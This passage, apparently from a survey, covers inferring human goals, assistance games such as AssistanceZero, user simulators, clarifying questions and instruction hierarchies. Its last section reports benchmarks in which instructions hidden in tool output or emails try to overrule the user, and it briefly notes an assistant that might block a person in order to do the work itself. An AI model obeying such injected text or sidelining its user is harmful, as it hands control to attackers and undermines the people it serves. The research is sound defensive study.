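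Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when too many fit, doesn't identify a person's goal. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description. A sensible description of a person needs a program about as long as one for a description with the opposite goal and the opposite planner. Some absurd descriptions need even shorter programs, for example that at every moment the person wants exactly what they are doing. The agent therefore needs some assumption about people that it can't learn from observation, perhaps that they rarely make mistakes in very easy tasks.

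Given such assumptions, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate the rest of the human model has to be. It proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. Both assume that the true goal is identifiable, which sets Armstrong and Mindermann's problem aside. The discouraging result is that a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's true policy and still lead to a badly wrong reward function. The proof makes the person deviate from the model at exactly the actions that the agent recorded, which is very unlikely in practice.

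The encouraging result is a bound:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D.

Here D is the average divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, in the situations the person actually meets. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that valuing chocolate more never makes a person more likely to choose vanilla. When the condition holds, halving D halves the bound. Tests in small grid worlds and a moon-landing game, with simulated biases and with real human demonstrations, were consistent with this result, though Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. The bound guarantees little in the case of the tomato habit, because a model that ignores the habit has a large D.

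The type of error also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming noisy rationality led to very poor inferences when people had other biases, such as a driver who plans only a short way ahead. Inferences were often much better when the model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examined mistakes about which options the person had. If the tomatoes had run out, taking bread would reveal little about the meal, but a robot that didn't know they were gone would treat the choice as evidence against soup. In the most extreme case, the person's choice looks to the robot like the worst one possible under their true goal, so the robot moves its belief towards the opposite goal. Some wrong assumptions about the options do much less harm, so designers who are unsure can err in the safer direction.

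*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. This sometimes worked better than a wrong assumption, but the learnable planner was only approximate, and the losses from the approximation far outweighed the gains from learning. The paper recommends a middle ground between assuming known biases and learning them from data. Most of this work assumes that a person's policy stays fixed, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out. Under that assumption, an agent would mistake a beginner's early errors for preferences, so the 2026 paper studies how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning the task.

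### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The person and the assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. The person sees the plan as a transparent overlay, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. Every correct placement or removal of a block earns a reward of 1, and every incorrect one earns −1. Some help, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

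The first assistant was trained with PPO, a popular policy-gradient method. A simulated person working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 block actions. With the basic PPO assistant, the simulated person needed 203, and the assistant's net contribution was zero. The main problem was a noisy training signal. The shared reward depended partly on the person's actions, which the assistant barely controlled, and even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes lost a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern the assistant could learn was that touching blocks was usually a mistake, so it learned to do almost nothing.

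Several adjustments raised the assistant's share of the house to 7.2%. One rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the reward and the next position after each move, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore has a network with four outputs, or heads:

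- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The goal head gives, for every cell of the grid, the probability of each type of block in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

The search builds a tree of possible futures. At each node it picks an assistant action that has scored well so far, or one that the policy head rates highly but the search has seldom tried. It then samples a human action from the human-action head and estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions. When the search reaches a new node, the value head estimates the reward still to come, and the program passes this estimate back up the branch. Training moves the policy head towards the actions the search preferred and trains the other heads to predict what happened.

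With the same simulated person, the assistant now built 27.0% of the house. The pair completed 79.8% of it, and the person needed only 158 block actions. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the search had helped by improving what the network learned. A version without memory contributed nothing. Another part of the training kept the goal head from drifting towards the most recent houses, and removing it lowered the assistant's share from 25.2% to 18.1% in a separate test.

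### Choosing the simulated person

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned by trial and error to build as efficiently as possible, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions, and three used piKL, which adds a search for rewarding moves to a cloned model. The recordings came from five people and only 18 building sessions. The person built alone in half of these sessions and had help from an experienced player in the other half.

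The table compares the two trial-and-error models with the cloned and piKL models that learned from all 18 sessions. The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicted the actions of real people building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
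| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The trial-and-error models were far too fast and predicted people poorly. Behaviour cloning predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated over a session, and it built much more slowly than people. The piKL model predicted almost as well and worked at about a human pace. An assistant was then trained with each of the eight models and tested with all of them. Assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst overall. Those trained with piKL models did best, although behaviour cloning predicted single actions better, so predicting the next action well is not enough to make a good practice partner.

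Five people can't show much of the variety in human behaviour, and an ordinary cloned model tends to lose even some of the variety in its training data. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, trained a model that periodically generates an internal description of its intention from the last few steps, then acts on it. The model can therefore behave differently in the same situation on different runs, and a designer can steer it by writing the description. In Overcooked, these models scored higher than other cloned models when paired with simulated people. Trivedi and colleagues suggest using them to test agents before release, although the Overcooked results didn't involve real human partners.

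### Results with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model in the table as the simulated person and compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. One worked like autocomplete, acting only when it was confident of the person's next move. The other then learned to copy a human expert assistant, much as developers fine-tune chatbots on human-written answers. The simulated person needed 245 block actions when working alone, 240 with the autocomplete assistant, 241 with the fine-tuned one and 179 with AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero had trained with this same simulated person, which probably improved its result, so the study with real people is the better test.

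Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an experienced human player who couldn't see the plan. The order varied so that practice wouldn't favour any one condition. On average, participants rated the human player 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the fine-tuned assistant 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and many liked how it learned from corrections.

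The study shows that a human model built from very little data can be good enough to train a useful assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test training on human ratings, so the study doesn't show that assistance games work better than that method. More than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and a rater would struggle to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. Every participant was also given a complete, unchanging plan, which people who ask for help often don't have.

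### Actions as lessons

So far the agent has assumed that the person ignores it. But people who want help may choose actions that hint at their goal, like the cook who takes tomatoes first. Researchers call such actions pedagogic, and they call an agent that expects them pragmatic.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates the difference with a building task. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the person going first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

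A literal robot assumes that the person picks any move that fits their own goal. Someone who wants A must place the block at the side, while someone who wants B can start with either move and places it at the side half the time. If the robot's initial belief in A is b, a block at the side raises it to 2b / (1 + b). When b is 0.2, for example, the new belief is only one third, so the robot still expects B, puts its block on top and spoils shape A. If the person had placed the block on top, the robot would have ruled out A. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants A therefore has no move that will get it, however rational they are.

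Now suppose the person thinks about how this robot will react, and knows that it occasionally makes mistakes. If they want B, their best move is to place the block on top, because that can't mean A. A block at the side must then mean A, so a robot that expects this reasoning becomes certain of the goal at once. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible joint plan whenever every goal has at least one signal of its own and signalling carries no penalty. Computing that plan is no harder than planning with a known goal.

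This solves only a narrow class of games. Each goal needs its own signal, so one step can't distinguish more goals than the person has actions, and the Minecraft task has about 20,000 actions for 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The proof also assumes nearly perfect reasoning, and the tests were simulations.

The pragmatic robot relies heavily on its assumption that the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that literal interpretation is more robust when the robot may be wrong about this, and their experiments with human data supported the result. In the block task, if 20% of people want A, a literal robot fails those people and no one else, whether they teach or not. A pragmatic robot never fails people who teach, but it fails 40% of those who don't, because half of those who want B place their block at the side and the robot concludes that they want A. The pragmatic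 robot is therefore the better choice here only if more than half of the people teach.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control even when its model of them is inaccurate. In the example, too, a person who has learned how the pragmatic robot interprets each move can always get the shape they want. The literal robot may therefore be safer with strangers, and the pragmatic one better with people who are used to it.

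### When both sides learn

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a person and an assistant adjust to each other over many rounds. In each round, the person sees the current goal and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the reward. They have to settle on a code that links goals to actions and actions to responses, but the person's actions also affect the reward directly, so the most informative action may not be the most useful one.

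The number of possible codes grows very quickly. With ten goals and five actions for each player, there are already 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. The researchers judge a pair of learners by its assistance regret,

α · (total reward of the best fixed code) − (total reward earned),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If this regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the pair's average reward eventually reaches at least a share α of the best possible.

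Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players that achieve this with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The proof treats the assistant's policy as a menu of action-and-response pairs, from which the person picks the best one for the current goal. A new item adds less value to a long menu than to a short one, and mathematicians already have good methods for problems with such diminishing returns. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless two classes of problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

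In this scheme, the person rarely changes their code, and the assistant adapts quickly after each change. With almost no prior agreement, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If both start with a shared table that translates sequences of the person's actions into assistant policies, regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

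Real people don't follow such an algorithm. The theory also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which a real assistant often can't. The goal may change from round to round, but not in response to the assistant's actions. When the goal does depend on those actions, the researchers prove fundamental limits on learning to assist, which matters for assistants that may influence what people want.

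### Can a language model play the user?

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the same approach might train a language-model agent. Chat messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would be the hidden goals. One language model, called a user simulator, would play the user, and another, given the goal, would judge the result. The simulator would serve as the human model, so the assistant would learn what people mean from the simulator's messages.

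Current simulated users are easier to help than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

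The simulators tended to give every detail at once, as Bao and colleagues argued, and seldom complained when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also rated the conversations more favorably than people did. The benchmark's automatic score often differed from people's judgments too: people considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures.

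A stronger model isn't reliably a better simulator. Four smaller models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation didn't close the gap either. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found, some habits became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The human users were playing assigned roles, which may have made them more patient or more careless than real customers. Most of the simulators in the study are well behind the best models of late 2026.

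An average can hide large differences between users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with American speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's predictions of success were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group, 20.3 for the second and 18.9 for Indian participants. An assistant trained with such a simulator would probably learn to understand some people better than others, and testing it with the same simulator wouldn't reveal the difference.

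Simulated users can also give a misleading picture of how hard a task is. On tasks the agent had never solved with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. Chance may explain part of this, since Seshadri and colleagues chose those tasks based on only five simulated runs each. On tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The simulated users were therefore not easier than people on every task.

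To improve simulators, researchers need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users and tested whether existing quality measures detected them. Some of the faulty users pursued the wrong goal, dropped the real user's requirements or approved broken work. Four earlier sets of measures each detected at most six of the ten faults, and some of their overall scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work. Training with such a user would bring back the main problem with human ratings, because work that merely passes would be rewarded as much as work that succeeds.

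Their measures caught all ten faults, but the same team had designed both the faults and the measures. They then tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had built things such as websites and games with an agent's help. One simulator came closest to the reference ranking of agents, while a different one best preserved each person's goals, requirements and manner. A developer who only wants to know which agent is better might choose the first. The second is probably better for training an assistant to work out what someone wants, because a simulated user who loses track of the goal teaches the assistant to misread real users.

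## When should an agent ask about an incomplete instruction?

An agent can learn what someone wants by watching them, but this is slow. If the agent can talk, it can also ask. Questions take up the person's time, though, so the agent has to decide which ones are worth asking.

An instruction can be ambiguous, with several reasonable readings, or it can leave out information the agent needs. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems with a task whose full instruction asks for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with missing information names the file without saying what to produce. An agent can resolve ambiguous wording by listing the readings and asking which one is right, but when information is missing, it first has to notice the gap.

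Sometimes a request is clear but leaves out information the agent needs to answer it. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who shows a photo and asks whether it was taken in the first or second half of the year. Even if the photo plainly shows summer, the answer depends on the hemisphere. The next section covers instructions that contradict each other.

### The value of a question

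Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s when information is worth its price. The agent should ask if the result it expects after hearing the answer, minus the result it expects from acting now, is greater than the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this rule to language-model agents. If b is the agent's belief about what the user wants, V(b) is the expected result of its best action under that belief. A question has the net value

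Σ P(y) · V(b after hearing y) − V(b) − c,

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose an instruction has two readings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A correct guess earns a reward of 10 and a wrong one −5. If the agent acts without asking, it should pick the more likely reading, which earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5 on average. If a question would reveal the right reading, the agent would always earn 10. The question is therefore worth asking if asking it reduces the reward by less than 4.5.

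The question's value of 4.5 is also the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the loss from one, or 0.3 × 15. A simpler agent might ask whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, such as 80%, but this rule ignores the size of the loss. If the wrong reading were worth 9 instead of −5, the agent would be just as unsure, but the question would be worth only 0.3. The question is also worth less when users sometimes answer wrongly. In the original example, it is worth 3 if they answer correctly 90% of the time and nothing if they do so only 70% of the time, because the agent's own guess is then as good.

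In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model supplies all the probabilities. It estimates how likely each possible goal is and proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers. It then predicts how a user with each goal would reply and how each reply would change its estimates of the goals. The agent asks the question whose expected benefit most outweighs the burden of asking it, and repeats the process until no question's benefit outweighs its burden. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it looks only one question ahead, so it can reject two questions that would be useful only together.

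### Why training discourages questions

Many chatbots rarely ask, and in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that the usual way of collecting human ratings is the cause. Raters read a conversation and compare possible next replies, so they never see the better answer that a question would have led to. A complete answer that assumes one meaning of "football" can therefore look more helpful to them than a question about which sport the user means. In the numerical example, these raters would credit the guess with its 5.5 but score the question only by the penalty for asking.

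Their remedy is to let the rater answer the chatbot's question, see its next reply, and only then judge. They tested this with simulated raters who had different readings in mind. Ties between a question and a direct answer went to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. Three language models trained this way gave answers that matched users' expectations about 4 to 5% better than when trained with ordinary ratings. However, a rating of the whole exchange doesn't show how much a particular question contributed, which later methods try to measure.

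### Counterfactual information gain

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward each question separately with a method called CIGAsk. One of their examples is the query "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", about a financial table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. Training on such a query has five steps:

1. The model makes five attempts. In each one it can think, ask up to three questions, and answer. Another language model, which knows that the user means 2019, plays the user.
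2. After each question, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted. The question's counterfactual information gain is log P(correct answer with the reply) − log P(correct answer without it).
3. The program scores the final answer by how many words it shares with the correct one.
4. It adds a bonus of 0.3 if the query was ambiguous and the model asked. It subtracts 0.3 if the model failed to ask about an ambiguous query or asked about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly earns no bonus.
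5. The program makes the choices in better-than-average attempts more likely. It credits the information gain only to the question that produced it.

Suppose the model asks which period the user means, and the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the model only asks for more context, the user may repeat the query, and the gain is then close to zero. In Li and colleagues' example, an untrained model asked the vague question and gave the wrong figure, while the trained model asked about the period and gave the correct one.

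The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on a set of financial questions. The answer score runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Answer score | Asks when query is ambiguous | Asks when query is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

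The bonus mostly teaches the model when to ask, and the information gain makes its questions more useful. The copy has to stay frozen, because the answer score fell to 0.607 when the model being trained scored its own questions. But the 26% rate of needless questions is high, because only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. At these rates, about three-fifths of the model's questions would go to people whose query was already clear. The bonus also requires someone to label every training query as ambiguous or clear.

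### Informative but useless questions

A question can tell an agent something about the user without helping it decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive would help the agent choose, but asking which airline the user prefers wouldn't.

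CLEAT therefore rewards a question for the difference it makes to the result:

value of a question = expected result after asking it − expected result of carrying on without it.

The program estimates the value of asking a question by replaying the conversation from the same point with the same hidden goal. In some replays the agent asks the question first, and in others it chooses what to do, which may include asking something else. A small model called a controller learns to predict the difference between the two kinds of replay, while the agent learns from the same replays. In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

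CIGAsk needs a known correct answer, whereas CLEAT needs only a score for the finished task. CIGAsk also keeps rewarding a question after the agent has learned to manage without it, because the frozen copy hasn't learned the same thing. CLEAT remeasures a question's value as the agent improves. Scores were 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points lower when the researchers fitted the controller only once, before training the agent. CLEAT's drawback is that nobody can replay a conversation with a real person from the same point several times.

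With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It scored 63.7% in travel planning, compared with 50.5% for the next best method, but led by only about one point in three settings. When the researchers guided training by information gain instead, scores were lower in all six settings they tested, and in two of them lower than with no guidance.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Ask Less, Ask Better* when they adapted Dong and colleagues' rule to estimate how much a question would reveal. With the same burden on the user, agents using this rule scored 4.6 points lower than agents that chose their questions freely.

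### Questions about bug reports

Replaying whole tasks is too expensive when each attempt takes a coding agent dozens of steps. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead reward questions for properties that should lead to success. Their model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters and writes the questions, and a separate agent then fixes the bug. The reward gives equal weight to four properties:

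- The bug report doesn't already contain the answer.
- The question is specific to this bug and doesn't repeat another one.
- The user can probably answer it.
- It asks for the kind of information that matters most for fixing bugs.

If a set of questions fails one check, it scores nothing on the later ones. To find out which information matters, the researchers removed details from bug reports and ran the coding agent 700 times. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details about the error itself, such as the error message, were most strongly linked to success, but the results were too uncertain to rank the categories of information firmly.

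They then tested the question writers on 250 reports with details removed. The coding agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without asking questions and 41.6% when given the full reports. When CLARITI wrote the questions, the agent fixed 36.8% after an average of 3.0 questions, and when GPT-5 wrote them, it fixed 35.6% after 5.1. The difference in success is only three bugs, so CLARITI's main advantage over GPT-5 is that it asks fewer questions.

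Without the part of the reward based on whether users can answer, success fell to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions. For a report about stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, while GPT-5 asked about spacing codes in an intermediate file that few users would open. Even so, only about 37% of either model's questions had an answer in the original report, which was the study's test of what a user could know. Real users may know more than they wrote down, or may have forgotten some of it.

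### Which gaps do the most harm?

The AM-Bench study rewrote each of 48 computer tasks in six incomplete ways, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context means details such as which data source to use, and constraints are rules about what the agent may do. Five language models attempted every version with each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and memory, for 20,160 runs in all. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and broke no rules.

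| Instruction | Finished | Kept the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
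| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions during these runs, so an agent that stopped to ask could count as having failed to finish. To correct for this in the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked something with the same system's average success with the complete instruction. This is generous because it assumes that any question gets the agent all the information it needs.

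Even on that assumption, answers would recover only about 38% of the success lost to a missing goal, 17% of that lost to missing context, and 4% of that lost to missing constraints. Agents with missing constraints finished as often as those with complete instructions, but broke a rule every time. This is partly a result of the design, since the tasks offer forbidden tools and the scoring enforces rules that the agent may never have seen. The pattern is still worrying, because an agent that lacks a rule can finish the job without noticing anything wrong, whereas one that lacks a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask.

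The harness also affected how often agents asked. Agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks on average with one of the four harnesses, and in about 9 to 11% with the others. Developers may therefore be able to make an agent ask more often by changing the harness, without retraining the model.

### When an answer comes too late

The answer to a clarifying question can lose its value while the agent works. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. To measure the effect of delay, they removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the usual number of steps. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed it was missing.

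The table gives the share of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Task and missing information | Given at start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Tool use, input data | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Coding, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Coding, input data | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

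In the tool-use tasks, telling the agent the goal lost most of its value by 30% of the way through and was almost useless by the end. Those tasks took only 6 to 20 steps and usually had one right approach, so the agent had to know the goal within the first few steps. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their coding results contradict this. In the coding tasks, even very late information about the goal or the input data was better than none, perhaps because an agent can rewrite its code. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little.

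In another 300 sessions, on simulated office tasks, agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are older than today's best, but the two that asked did so at a poor time for questions about the goal, which an agent should settle before it starts.

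### Handing over control

Sometimes an agent knows what the person wants but can't do it, so it hands control to an expert and takes it back later. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, call this problem Learning to Yield and Request Control. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the agent or the expert chooses the next action. Each step the expert takes reduces the total reward by α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 1, handing over the whole task earns about zero. As with asking a question, calling the expert is worthwhile only if the improvement outweighs the penalty.

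The agent has mastered its training tasks and never needed help with them, so it must learn when to ask an expert it has never encountered for help with new tasks. Danesh and colleagues choose a policy by simulating this situation, with the trained agent acting as the expert and a less-trained copy acting as the agent that needs help.

One study compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks. Most of the methods call the expert when the agent's confidence is low or the situation looks unfamiliar. No method came first in more than three environments, and calling the expert at random, with a well-chosen probability, was among the strongest. Much better policies exist, though. A policy trained with the real expert and the test tasks, which the rules of the problem forbid, did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. These policies usually worked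 better with the situation itself as input than with only the agent's internal signals, so an agent's own confidence seems to be a poor guide to when it needs help.

### The cost to the person

The value-of-information rule needs a penalty c for each question, but researchers usually pick a number or just count questions. In their study of interruption budgets, Zhang and colleagues give every question a penalty of 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking. They use a language model to score the last two.

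To check this measure, two annotators compared 120 pairs of customer-service conversations. Among pairs with the same number of questions, they found the conversation that scored higher on the measure more tiring in 75% of the judgments that weren't ties. Pointless questions explained most of this, and their length explained little. But the annotators only read simulated conversations, and nobody interrupted them during their own work. The burden a question places on a busy person, and how it changes over a day of such questions, remains largely unmeasured.

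Limiting agents to one question lowered the cost by 73% and kept 49% of the reward that unlimited questions had added. A limit of two lowered the cost by 52% and kept 71% of the added reward, and a limit of three lowered it by 36% and kept 80%. The right limit depends on the agent as well as the user. In telephone and internet support, GPT-6 Astra gained 31.9 points from an average of 1.6 questions, while the much older GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from an average of 5.7 questions.

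Most of these studies of language-model agents simulate the user, and simulated users tend to be easier to help than people, as the previous section described. The choice of simulator can even reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that checks each question against a record of what the user has already said. When the agent could ask only one question, this check raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 11.7 points with simulated users who revealed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points with simulated users who followed the benchmark's original instructions.

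### Not knowing what is missing

The hardest gaps to fill are those the agent doesn't notice. In the example with two readings, suppose the agent gives the second one a probability of 0.02 when it should be 0.3. It then values the question at 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 instead of 4.5, and will probably not ask. The mistake is in the probabilities, so a better formula wouldn't help.

Agents commonly seem to miss requirements that users leave out. In shopping tasks where users held back about seven requirements each, agents that could ask unlimited questions found out only 31% of them. Cao and colleagues trained a separate model to notice gaps. They took 266 image questions that needed outside information and made a second version of each with that information added, so the model could learn to tell complete questions from incomplete ones. Developers can do this only for gaps someone has already thought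 of, and the missing rules in AM-Bench show how much harm unanticipated gaps can do.

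## Which instruction should an agent follow when instructions conflict?

Even complete instructions can conflict. A company may forbid what a user asks for, two users may want opposite things, or one person may give an order that seems to go against their own wishes. The agent can often ask someone to resolve the conflict, as the previous section described, but it still needs a rule for when nobody is available or the people it asks disagree.

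### Sources of different rank

A language-model agent reads instructions from several sources in one conversation. The company that runs it writes a system message, which comes before anything the user types. The user then makes requests, and tools return web pages, files and emails that may also contain instructions. An instruction hierarchy ranks these sources, and the agent should follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues proposed the usual order in 2024, with the system message above the user and the user above tool output.

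Much of an agent's security depends on how it ranks conflicting instructions. If text in an email could overrule the user, anyone who can email the user could control the agent.

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some, the user asked for something the system message prohibited. In others, a tool's output contained an instruction that would have changed how the agent handled the user's task. The table shows how often, on average, the models followed the higher-ranked instruction.

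| What the higher-ranked instruction protects | System message against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and format of the answer | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accurate and complete content | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Private information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which actions the agent may take | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Details of permitted actions | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | – |
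| The user's original task | – | 66.6% |
| Average | 84.6% | 69.6% |

When similar tasks contained no conflict, the models handled them correctly more than 96% of the time, so the conflict caused most of the failures. Several models were better at refusing unauthorised actions than at reporting a document accurately when the document told them not to. A user would probably notice an unwanted purchase sooner than a distorted summary.

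Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and models that did well on one kind of conflict did not always do well on the other. Grok 4.20 followed the system message 92.7% of the time but the user's instructions only 61.2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes in the tests with tool output. A detailed warning in the system message about untrusted tool output raised the average score in those tests from 63.4% to 76.2%.

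Organisations often need more than three ranks. A group chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, but the model receives all their messages as coming from "the user". *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a number next to each instruction and tells the model to follow the one with the lower number when two conflict. A coding task might contain an instruction of rank 3 to indent with tabs and one of rank 7 to indent with four spaces. Each coding task had 12 such style instructions, of which the model should have followed six on average.

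The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 42.7% of the 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 in 39.4%. A model failed the whole task if it broke one instruction, so a model that got each of six instructions right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 53% of tasks. This strict scoring doesn't fully explain the low scores, because accuracy also fell by 7 to 24 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues added more ranks and conflicts but kept the number of winning instructions fixed.

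More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%. The models were sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. In a version where higher numbers win, the researchers changed each number by up to three without changing the order. For five of six models, at least 8% of the results switched between success and failure, though ordinary variation between runs may explain some of this.

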